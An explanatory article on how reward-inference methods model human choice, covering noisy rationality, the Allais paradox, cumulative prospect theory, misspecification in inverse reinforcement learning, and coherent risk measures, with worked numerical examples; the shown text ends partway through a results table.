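# Risk attitudes, prospect theory and cognitive biases in reward inference

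## What do reward learners assume, and what does prospect theory say instead?

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Engineers use it when they cannot specify by hand what a machine should aim for. For example, a robot records how someone stacks cups, a navigation app logs the routes its users take, and a company training a language model asks people which of two answers they prefer. In each case, software converts the behaviour into a reward, a number for how good an outcome is for that person. When the data are demonstrated sequences of actions, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

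Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Suppose a driver can get to work by a side road, which always takes 30 minutes, or by the motorway, which takes 20 minutes on four days in five and 55 minutes on the fifth. The motorway averages 27 minutes, yet she takes the side road nearly every morning. She may like the view, she may mind one very late arrival more than she values several early ones, or she may treat jams as more frequent than they are. An app that learns from her trips needs an assumption, called an observation model, about how her values produce her choice of road. If its designers assume that she minimises average travel time, the app will infer that the side road has some hidden attraction, but it need not if they allow for caution.

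*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) observes that any reward-learning method contains a model of the human who generates the data. The method's designers may not discuss this model. According to the paper, the classical models are a person who always picks the best option and a person who does so with noise.

### Noisy rationality

The noisy version, also called the Boltzmann model, makes better options exponentially more likely:

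P(a) ∝ exp(θR(a))

Here R(a) is the expected reward of option a, and dividing by the sum of the same expression over all options turns the scores into probabilities. The parameter θ sets the noise, so the person chooses at random when θ = 0 and almost always picks the best option when θ is large. With only two options, the rewards affect the probabilities only through their difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers, uses this rule. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), it remains the standard model in RLHF, and developers usually treat θ as one fixed number.

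The noise in a person's choices is useful to the learner. If she always took her favourite option, an observer would learn which one it was but not how much worse the others were. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows formally that if all one knows is that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks with experience, her behaviour generally reveals only her preferred action in each situation. But if she follows the Boltzmann formula, her occasional second-best choices limit the error in the whole estimated reward function. The paper also points out that, oddly, a person would need a perfect estimate of what every option is worth to choose exactly by the formula.

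Noisy rationality has a more serious limit when outcomes are uncertain. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. If reward is money, noisy rationality gives the certain $100 a probability of about 2% at θ = 1, 40% at θ = 0.1, and at most 50%, at θ = 0. As the researchers explain on the Stanford AI Lab blog, no value of θ makes the option with the lower expected reward the most likely choice. If three people in four take the $100, the best the model can do is set θ to zero and predict an even split, which misses their preference for the certain option.

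### Expected value, expected utility and the Allais choices

Part of the problem is equating reward with money. The oldest rule for choosing between uncertain prospects, which Blaise Pascal proposed in the seventeenth century, is to maximise expected value, the sum of each possible amount of money multiplied by its probability. A person who follows this rule is risk-neutral. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, notes that most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, and that this preference does not seem irrational.

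In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra unit of money brings less satisfaction the more one already has. He replaced money x with a utility u(x), for which he chose the logarithm of total wealth, and maximised the expected utility Σ p·u(x). Probabilities enter this sum undistorted, so a person's attitude to risk depends only on the curvature of u. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, an observer can recover the utility function from pairwise choices alone. This is reward inference that assumes the person's choices are perfectly consistent.

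A learner that puts expected utility inside the exponential can therefore give the cautious option the higher probability. Kwon and colleagues call taking the $100 "suboptimal", which is true only if reward is money. But Bernoulli's logarithmic utility explains this caution only at low wealth, because anyone with more than about $290 in total should accept the 80% chance of $130. Explaining why wealthier people refuse it requires a utility function that curves much more sharply over very small sums.

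Some choices don't fit any utility curve. Maurice Allais described a pair of them in 1953, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets out as follows. The first decision is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first decision and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. In an experiment that Slovic and Tversky published in 1974, 17 of 29 subjects did so.

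Under expected utility, both decisions depend on the same comparison. In each decision, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, and cancelling it leaves 0.11·u($1m) against 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0). Someone who prefers the first of these in one decision must also prefer it in the other.

Expected utility theory still fails when choices are noisy, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference in expected utility, which is the same in both decisions. The formula therefore predicts that the same share of people will choose the safer option both times, whatever their utility functions and whatever θ. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a pair of problems with this structure, with prizes that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. The safer option was chosen by 68% in the first problem and 23%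 in the second. Results of this kind led economists and psychologists to look for theories in which people's responses to probabilities, as well as to amounts of money, can be nonlinear.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The best known of these is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of their 1979 prospect theory. CPT evaluates a gamble in four steps.

The first element of CPT is a reference point, the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. CPT defines value over changes from this point, whereas expected utility is usually defined over total wealth.

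Second, a value function turns each change x into subjective value:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

Exponents below 1 mean that the step from $10 to $20 matters more than the step from $110 to $120. They also imply that people are inclined to gamble when every outcome is a loss. The factor λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight people give a loss over an equal gain.

Third, a weighting function distorts probabilities:

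w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses is the same but has a separate exponent, δ. When the exponent is 1, w(p) equals p. With the 1992 value for gains, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%.

Fourth, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. For a loss, it is w of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w of the chance of doing worse. The 1979 theory had weighted each probability separately, which gives absurd results once a gamble has many outcomes. Imagine a ticket that pays some whole number of dollars from $91 to $100, each with a 10% chance. Separate weighting with the 1992 curve would raise each 10% to nearly 19% and value the ticket at about 103 units, against 57.5 for a certain $100, although the ticket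 never pays more than $100. (In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people strike out obviously inferior options before they evaluate anything.)

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the weights with a die. An even number wins that many dollars and an odd number loses that many. Their median parameters give these weights:

| Outcome | Probability | Formula for the weight | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
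| Win $6 | 1/6 | w⁺(1/6) | 0.239 |
| Win $4 | 1/6 | w⁺(2/6) − w⁺(1/6) | 0.097 |
| Win $2 | 1/6 | w⁺(3/6) − w⁺(2/6) | 0.085 |
| Lose $1 | 1/6 | w⁻(3/6) − w⁻(2/6) | 0.105 |
| Lose $3 | 1/6 | w⁻(2/6) − w⁻(1/6) | 0.119 |
| Lose $5 | 1/6 | w⁻(1/6) | 0.231 |

All six faces are equally likely, but the best and the worst each get roughly two to three times the weight of any of the other four. The value of the game is the sum of each outcome's weight times its v(x), which comes to about −1.4, so a person with these parameters refuses a game that pays 50 cents on average.

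### Where the 1992 numbers come from

The medians are α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 for gains and δ = 0.69 for losses. These estimates come from 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory, though machine learning researchers often treat them as universal constants. Each student received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. The gambles were hypothetical, so the students' choices did not affect their pay. Most gambles had two outcomes, and the largest sum was $400. A computer showed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the student indicated which amounts were better than the gamble. A second, finer list then narrowed down the amount at which the student's preference switched.

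The switching points show that subjects sought risk with unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided it with likely gains and unlikely losses. The median subject valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, and a 95% chance at only $78. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance was only as bad as losing $84. The full pattern held for 22 of the 25 subjects. Subjects were also loss averse, wanting a possible win of about $101 before they would accept an even chance of losing $50.

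Individual answers were much noisier than the medians suggest. When subjects priced the same gamble in two sessions, the prices correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative pattern more than the parameter estimates, and later researchers have disputed how well the estimates apply to other people and stakes. The estimates were fitted to sums of up to $400 and do not extend to the millions of dollars in Allais's problem. They fail to reproduce the Allais choices, which the theory is meant to accommodate. The weighting curve has the right shape, since it rises about ten times as much between 99% and 100% as between 10% and 11%. But an exponent of 0.88 makes $5 million worth more than four times as much as $1 million, so the theory predicts that people will choose the lottery in Allais's first decision.

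### From a theory of choice to an observation model

Stakes of $100 and $130 are within the range used to estimate the parameters. The certain $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The $130 prize has a value of about 72.5, and its 80% chance carries a decision weight of about 0.607, so the gamble is worth about 44.0. CPT therefore favours the certain $100, even though the gamble has a higher expected value of $104. Nearly all of this reversal comes from the probability weighting. With the same value function and undistorted probabilities, the gamble would still be worth slightly more than the sure sum, 58.0 to 57.5.

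To make an observation model out of this, Kwon and colleagues keep the exponential and change what goes inside it:

P(a) ∝ exp(θV(a)), where V(a) is the CPT value of option a.

With θ = 0.1, the probability of taking the $100 is now about 79%. (The two θs are not strictly comparable, since one multiplies dollars and the other multiplies subjective value.) Kwon and colleagues also rescale the decision weights to sum to 1, which Tversky and Kahneman do not, but this makes no difference for gambles with only gains, like this one, because their weights already sum to 1. The ordinary Boltzmann model is the special case where α, β, λ, γ and δ all equal 1, so the richer model adds five parameters to estimate.

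Prospect theory also gives no rule for setting the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman say that no formal theory exists of how people frame a decision. Changing the reference point can change the driver's choice even if the roads and her parameters stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1992 values apply to minutes as they do to dollars. If she regards 30 minutes as normal, the side road has value 0 and the motorway, with its likely gain of 10 minutes and possible loss of 25, has a value of about −5.2, so she takes the side road. If she regards the 20-minute run as normal, the side road is a certain loss worth about −17.1 and the motorway is a risky one worth about −13.2, so she takes the motorway.

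### Predicting, inferring and serving

The requirements for such a model depend on its use. Buchak distinguishes three kinds of decision theory: descriptive theory predicts what people will choose, interpretive theory works out their beliefs and desires, and normative theory deals with what they ought to choose. An AI system may need to do all three for the same person.

To predict choices, a model only has to get their frequencies right. A robot that must guess whether its partner will take the safe option doesn't need to know why the partner would take it.

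Inferring what she values is harder because different causes can produce the same choice. A person who refuses the 80% chance of $130 may have the 1992 parameters, but she could just as well perceive the probability correctly and have a value function with an exponent of 0.80. Both models predict the refusal, but they imply different values of money to her. Buchak raises the deeper worry that people may have no stable set of desires to infer if their desires shift with how someone presents the options.

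Prospect theory alone cannot settle what an assistant should choose for her. Tversky and Kahneman offer it as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". If she refuses the gamble because the extra $30 matters little to her, the assistant should take the $100. If she refuses because she treats an 80% chance as though it were 61%, she might or might not be glad if the assistant took the gamble. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, gave a pair of answers that violated it when Allais put such choices to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking it over, he decided that he had made an error and changed his preferences. The business executives whom Kenneth MacCrimmon studied in 1968 were less willing to change theirs. After hearing arguments on both sides, they corrected other inconsistencies in their choices far more readily than the ones Allais had described.

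## What goes wrong when risk attitudes are ignored?

A learner that assumes people maximise expected reward has to explain a person's caution through the reward it infers. It may infer that the safe option has some hidden appeal, as the navigation app would with the side road, or it may overestimate how bad the risky option's worst outcome is for the person. Most IRL research assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

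### A shortcut with a 1% chance of a collision

Suppose the operator of a delivery robot is indifferent between leaving the robot where it is, which is worth 0 to her, and sending it down a shortcut. The shortcut has a 99% chance of a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of a collision, which is a loss of unknown size L. A risk-neutral learner solves 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × L and infers that L is 99.

Now suppose that she really follows cumulative prospect theory, with λ = 2.25 and the 1992 weighting functions, and that her value function is otherwise linear. The 99% chance then has a decision weight of 0.912 and the 1% chance a weight of 0.0397, so her indifference means

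0.912 × 1 = 2.25 × 0.0397 × L

and L is about 10. The risk-neutral learner has overestimated the cost of a collision nearly tenfold. Loss aversion accounts for a factor of 2.25 and probability weighting for a factor of about 4.3. (If one regards loss aversion as part of how bad a collision really is for her, the right figure is 23, which is still less than a quarter of 99.)

The mistake does no harm as long as the robot only meets shortcuts with the same odds, because both accounts predict the same choice. But then an engineer could simply copy her behaviour. As Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the reason to infer a reward at all is that the robot may have to act under different conditions. With the same parameters, the smallest gain that would make her accept a shortcut changes with the chance of a collision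 as follows:

| Chance of collision | Smallest gain she accepts | Smallest gain the robot accepts if a collision costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 11 |
| 50% | 25 | 99 |

The robot is too cautious when collisions are more likely than in the original choice, and not cautious enough when they are less likely. Correcting the collision penalty to 10 would not make it choose as she does either. If it then maximised expected reward, it would accept the original shortcut for a gain of about 0.1, a tenth of what she requires.

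### A simulated robot among pedestrians

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this error causes, using a simulated robot and no human subjects. The robot moved through corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene it had seven actions: going forward, slowing down, stopping, turning left or right, and moving forward to the left or right. The researchers simulated each action 50 times with pedestrians who moved according to a standard crowd model. The true reward was a weighted sum of five features of each run: the smallest distance to a pedestrian (weight 0.10), how far the robot made pedestrians deviate (−0.20), its progress towards the goal (0.30), the smoothness of its path (0.05) and the number of collisions (−0.25).

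Three kinds of synthetic teacher then compared pairs of actions, with some noise. One judged them by expected utility, one by CPT with the 1992 parameter values, and one by a stronger version of CPT with λ = 3 and weighting exponents of 0.5. The CPT teachers used a later weighting formula by Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), which distorts small probabilities somewhat more than the 1992 formula does. With an exponent of 0.69, it turns a 2% chance into 7.7%, compared with 6.2% under the 1992 formula. With 50 runs, the experiment could not represent events with less than a 2% chance, so it could not include collisions as unlikely as the one in the shortcut example.

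Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the comparisons. The expected-utility learner estimated only the five reward weights, while the CPT learner estimated the weights and the CPT parameters together. The team measured regret, the difference in value between the action the teacher would choose and the action the learned model chose, in scenes that neither learner had trained on, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

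With either CPT teacher, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. With the expected-utility teacher, the expected-utility learner had the lower regret, although the CPT learner could in principle have found the right answer because expected utility is a special case of CPT. Tung and colleagues attribute the CPT learner's higher regret in this case to unnecessary flexibility, which makes learning less efficient.

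These results are consistent with the mechanism in the shortcut example, but the test favoured CPT because the CPT learner assumed exactly the form of bias that the CPT teachers had. Regret also depends on the weights only through the chosen actions, so a learner with a wrong collision weight could still do well if a wrong loss-aversion parameter happened to compensate for it. Choices alone may not be enough to tell the effects of the two apart. Tung and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave validation with people to future work.

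### Biased behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had already studied a wider range of biases, also with simulated people. Experimenters cannot choose which biases a real person has, and they cannot look up her true reward to check what a learner has inferred. The researchers started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the expected immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. They then altered one part of it at a time:

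| Part altered | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Noisy rationality |
| Probabilities of what happens next | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | "Prospect bias": gains and losses enter as logarithms, and a factor c multiplies losses |
| Adding up rewards over time | Attention to the best moment only |
| Discounting | Too low a discount factor; a short planning horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

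Their prospect bias is only part of prospect theory, because it leaves probabilities undistorted.

In the main experiment, the simulated person moved around 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and had one of 64 possible reward functions. The learner was given her bias and its strength, observed up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. When the learner's model is correct, its average log loss equals its remaining uncertainty about the reward. The drop from its initial uncertainty is the mutual information between behaviour and reward, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the reward.

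For seven of the eight biases, the researchers found at least one strength at which a biased person revealed more than a perfectly rational one. Optimistic people revealed the most. The exception was prospect bias, so on this evidence loss aversion does not make a person more informative, even to a learner that models it correctly.

This happens because rational people with different values often behave the same way. Noise helps because occasional second-best choices show how much worse the other options are. But if one of two options is better by 10/θ, a noisily rational person turns it down only about once in 22,000 choices, so a real learner would wait a long time for that evidence.

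Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation of a car merging between two slower ones. The four possible drivers differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up their speed. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, all four merged in much the same way, and the learner's log loss fell by only 0.004 from its starting value of about 1.39. When the driver planned three steps ahead, those that gave speed enough weight went off the road to overtake the front car, while the others merged. Log loss then fell by 0.696, roughly the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The researchers suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots, though they would need user studies to test this.

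### When the learner has the wrong bias

All of this requires the learner to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume noisy rationality for people with other biases, its inferences worsened by much more than they differed between correctly modelled biases. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. This can happen because log loss is high when the learner is confidently wrong. With 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that ignores the data has a log loss of 4.2, whereas one that ends up giving the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9.

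In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a cut-off planning horizon and steep discounting. An approximate model of a bias can therefore be useful, at least when it assumes the right general kind of bias.

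Theoretical work is less reassuring about small errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers the same ranking however wrong its noise parameter is. But if it is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate or the probabilities of what happens next, the distance is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance they describe as very large.

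The shortcut shows how such a small error can matter so much. If the chance of a collision is 1%, adding c to the reward for getting through and subtracting 99c from the reward for a collision leaves the expected reward unchanged for any c, so the learner cannot infer c from her choice. If the chance is really 1.1%, the same change lowers the expected reward by 0.1c, which grows without limit as c increases. Probability weighting differs slightly from a wrong belief about probabilities, because the weights depend on how the outcomes rank, but a learner that ignores it faces a similar problem.

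Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the reward, but in their example the bias falls on exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe. They show that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour under two assumptions. The first is that the data single out one reward, and the second is log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward of an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch away. They also collected demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, from ten people who tended to misjudge gravity. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's location steadily improved as its model moved from near-optimal play towards a policy that imitated these people.

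The disagreement is mostly about those assumptions. Skalse and Abate object that data rarely single out one reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also note that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank behaviour in opposite ways. Their guarantees cover the worst case over all rewards, and they accept that restricting the rewards a learner considers might avoid some of their negative results. The Lunar Lander result is encouraging but only indirect evidence about risk attitudes, because misjudging gravity is an error about physics.

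More data does not correct a wrong model of the demonstrator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, and finds that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. A wrong noise level, however, only rescales the reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a robot is so wrong about which options a person had that its estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of her true reward.

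### Is a richer model always safer?

The shortcut example gives designers a reason to be cautious about building in every bias that psychologists have documented. If the operator is risk-neutral and her true penalty for a collision is 99, a learner that assumes the 1992 prospect theory values will infer a penalty of about 10. The correction is then worse than no correction, and in this case it leads the robot to take too many collision risks.

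A learner can estimate the parameters from her choices instead, but that takes data, as Tung and colleagues' experiment showed with the expected-utility teacher. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, found that a model with the correct bias and the correct parameter can still do worse than a simpler one. They simulated people who discounted the future hyperbolically, by a factor of 1/(1 + kt) after t steps, and an app that decided when to nudge them towards a distant goal such as doing their physiotherapy. One version of the app used a close approximation to hyperbolic discounting, while another assumed exponential discounting by a fixed factor of 1/(1 + k) per step. Both were given k but had to learn from experience how actions led from one state to another.

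Across 1,000 random environments, the exponential version earned more reward. The hyperbolic version predicted more accurately how much people valued their options, but it missed more of the nudges they needed. It did as well as an app with complete information when the researchers gave it the true transitions, so its worse performance came from combining a complicated model with poor estimates of the environment. The result does not justify ignoring bias, because Moore and colleagues derived the simple discount rate from the person's actual k and chose it so that the app would err toward nudging too often. Their experiment also tested only discounting and did not address risk.

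*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows how easily a wrong model of risk attitudes can be selected because it is flexible. Cueva compared expected utility with a theory in which value is linear and people only distort probabilities, each with two parameters. He simulated noisy valuations of 50 lotteries, 10,000 times for each theory. When the simulated people followed expected utility, two standard criteria that penalise models by their number of parameters selected it only 48% of the time, and cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out data, selected it 68% of the time. When they distorted probabilities, all three methods selected the right theory more than 99% of the time. The probability-weighting function can bend in more ways than the utility function, so it often fits the noise in expected-utility valuations better than expected utility does. A criterion that measures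 this flexibility directly selected the true theory 99% of the time in both cases.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a person distorts probabilities. But when Cueva applied his criterion to valuations from a real experiment, it still favoured fairly simple models with probability weighting over richer versions of prospect theory.

Models with too little structure can also predict poorly when conditions change. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) trained several methods on how people valued lotteries and tested them on other groups of subjects. Within a single group, general-purpose machine learning methods such as random forests usually beat the economic models. On new groups, however, a random forest's normalised errors ran from 1.02 to 6.42 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, against 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory. Cumulative prospect theory's advantage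 nearly vanished when all the groups had valued the same lotteries.

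## How do coherent risk measures capture caution?

A learner that uses cumulative prospect theory has to assume particular formulas for value and probability. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues tried to assume less in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017). They required only that a person's way of scoring uncertain costs obey four rules, which Artzner and colleagues had proposed in 1999, and inferred the rest from the person's behaviour. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it in a more realistic driving simulator.

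### Four rules for scoring an uncertain cost

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost Z, such as a journey time, into a single number. Someone who uses it picks the action with the lowest number. The simplest risk measure is the average, which a risk-neutral person uses. A risk measure is coherent if it obeys four axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | For journey times |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A road that is never slower than another cannot score worse |
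| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a | Ten extra minutes for certain add ten to the score |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) for k ≥ 0 | Doubling every possible time doubles the score |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | A trip with two uncertain legs scores no worse than the two legs scored separately |

Subadditivity reflects the fact that a cautious person prefers to diversify, since a loss on one investment may coincide with a gain on the other.

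Positive homogeneity departs from expected utility, where caution depends on the size of the stakes. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, under expected utility, even slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistically strong risk aversion over large ones, a drawback that Singh and colleagues mention. Positive homogeneity avoids this problem, but it also implies that people are exactly as cautious about seconds as about hours.

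### Conditional value-at-risk and the risk envelope

A standard example of a coherent measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. The level α, which has nothing to do with the α in prospect theory, sets how large a share of the outcomes to average. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

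CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / α }

The best ν is the cutoff where the worst α share begins. The commuter's motorway usually takes 20 minutes, but has a 20% chance of a jam that makes it 55. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average of 27 minutes. At α = 0.5, the worst half of her mornings consists of the 20% with a jam and another 30% without one, so CVaR is (0.2 × 55 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.5 = 34 minutes. At α = 0.2, it is 55 minutes. The side road always takes 30 minutes, so its CVaR is 30 at every α, and she prefers it whenever her α is below 0.7.

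There is another way to get the 34. If a jam had a 40% chance, the motorway would take 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 20 = 34 minutes on average. According to a representation theorem by Artzner and colleagues, every coherent measure works like this when the number of possible outcomes is finite:

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i)Z(i)

P is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope, and the score is the worst average cost over that set. For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 0.5, the probability of a jam can therefore rise from 20% to at most 40%. If the envelope contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains all distributions, only the worst possible outcome matters to her, and the motorway scores 55.

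The theorem lets a learner estimate the set P without choosing CVaR or any other formula in advance. Majumdar and colleagues assume only that P has flat faces.

### Unknown probabilities

Decision theorists call a choice risky when the probabilities are known and ambiguous when they are not. The commuter's choice is ambiguous because nobody tells the commuter that jams happen on one day in five. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat risk and ambiguity differently. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix when a red ball wins $10, and they still prefer it when a black ball wins instead.

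No single belief about the unknown urn explains both choices. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies a belief that the unknown urn holds fewer than 50 red balls, while preferring the known urn when black wins implies a belief that the unknown urn holds more than 50. Changing the utility of $10 does not remove this contradiction.

A set of beliefs does explain them. Suppose a person considers anything from 40 to 60 red balls possible and judges each bet by its lowest average payoff over that range. She values a bet on red from the unknown urn as though it held 40 red balls, and a bet on black as though it held 60 red balls. Either bet is worth $4 to her, compared with $5 for the known urn. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the extreme case in which she considers every mix possible, so both bets on the unknown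 urn are worth nothing to her.

### How the learner cuts the envelope down

The basic algorithm assumes that the learner knows the costs, and that the person knows what might happen but not how likely it is. Suppose a driver is following a car that may brake, and she chooses a gap of u car lengths. If the car ahead keeps going, her cost is u², because she has fallen behind. If it brakes, her cost is (10 − u)². She leaves a gap of 4.

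The learner starts with an envelope that contains every probability of braking from 0 to 1. At the driver's best gap, a slightly longer or shorter one can't improve her score. There must therefore be a worst-case distribution under which the benefit of a longer gap exactly balances its drawback. If the probability of braking is q, they balance when u = 10q, so her gap of u = 4 gives q = 0.4. Her average cost under that distribution is 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 16 = 24. Since this is her worst case, no distribution in her envelope can give the chosen gap a higher average cost. The average cost is 16 + 20q, so the learner discards every q above 0.4.

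With more than two possible events, many distributions can satisfy the balancing condition. The learner then uses linear programming, a fast method for optimisation under linear constraints, to find the one with the highest average cost, and discards every distribution with a higher average cost than that. Each observed action removes part of the set. The set that remains after the last observation is the estimate, and it always contains the true envelope if her actions were optimal.

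Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the estimate predicts her actions exactly. The proof assumes that the demonstrations are all optimal and come arbitrarily close to every situation in the region of interest. It also assumes that her costs change continuously with the situation, grow without limit for extreme actions, and are strictly convex in her action, which guarantees a single best choice. If the costs are not convex, there is no proof that the predictions converge. In simulations with three possible events, the prediction error dropped sharply within about ten demonstrations.

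The theorem does not guarantee that the learner recovers the envelope itself. In the gap example, the learner keeps every probability from 0 to 0.4, but the driver would leave the same gap if her envelope contained only 0.4. To tell these two envelopes apart, the learner would need to see her in situations where braking is the better outcome for her.

The cuts are also permanent, so a single careless action could remove part of the true envelope for good. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if a driver starts out cautious and becomes risk-neutral halfway through, the algorithm will still conclude that she is cautious.

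### Separating costs from probabilities

Usually the learner does not know the costs either. Both versions of the method describe them as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close to the car ahead, with unknown weights that add up to 1. Behaviour then depends on the products of event probabilities and feature weights. The algorithm treats each product as one unknown, which keeps the problem linear. If braking has a probability of 0.4 and closeness has a weight of 0.75, the products are:

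| | Too close | Too far behind | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Car ahead keeps going | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Because the weights and the probabilities each add up to 1, the table's row sums give the probabilities and its column sums give the weights. This is exact only if each entry is the product of its row's probability and its column's weight, which linear programming cannot enforce. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the corners of the estimated set agree on the weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimates clustered near the true values.

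### Preparing and reacting

A driver faces a series of such choices. Both teams divide each period into a "prepare" phase, in which she puts her car where she can cope with whatever comes next, and a "react" phase, after the car ahead has made its move. The learner sees her reaction only to the move that happened. Majumdar and colleagues therefore learn the costs from the react phases, when no uncertainty remains, and then compute how she would have reacted to the other moves.

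This becomes intractable if she plans across several moves, so Singh and colleagues switch to maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed driving most probable. They fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and estimate how far in each face lies, together with the cost weights. In their driving study, the faces amount to a lowest and a highest probability for each move. The model then applies noisy rationality to risk scores:

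P(u) ∝ exp(−θρ(u))

Here u is one of 15 typical sequences of steering and acceleration, and ρ(u) is its risk score, which takes into account the moves that follow. This version allows for imperfect driving, but the proof of convergence and the guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope no longer apply.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues had ten people drive a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow an "erratic driver" as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, with a probability of 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Each had a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data. The comparison model was risk-neutral,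 used the true probabilities and had the same kind of noise.

The risk-sensitive model improved the predictions by these average percentages, with the largest improvement in distance first:

| Participant | Distance to the lead car | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
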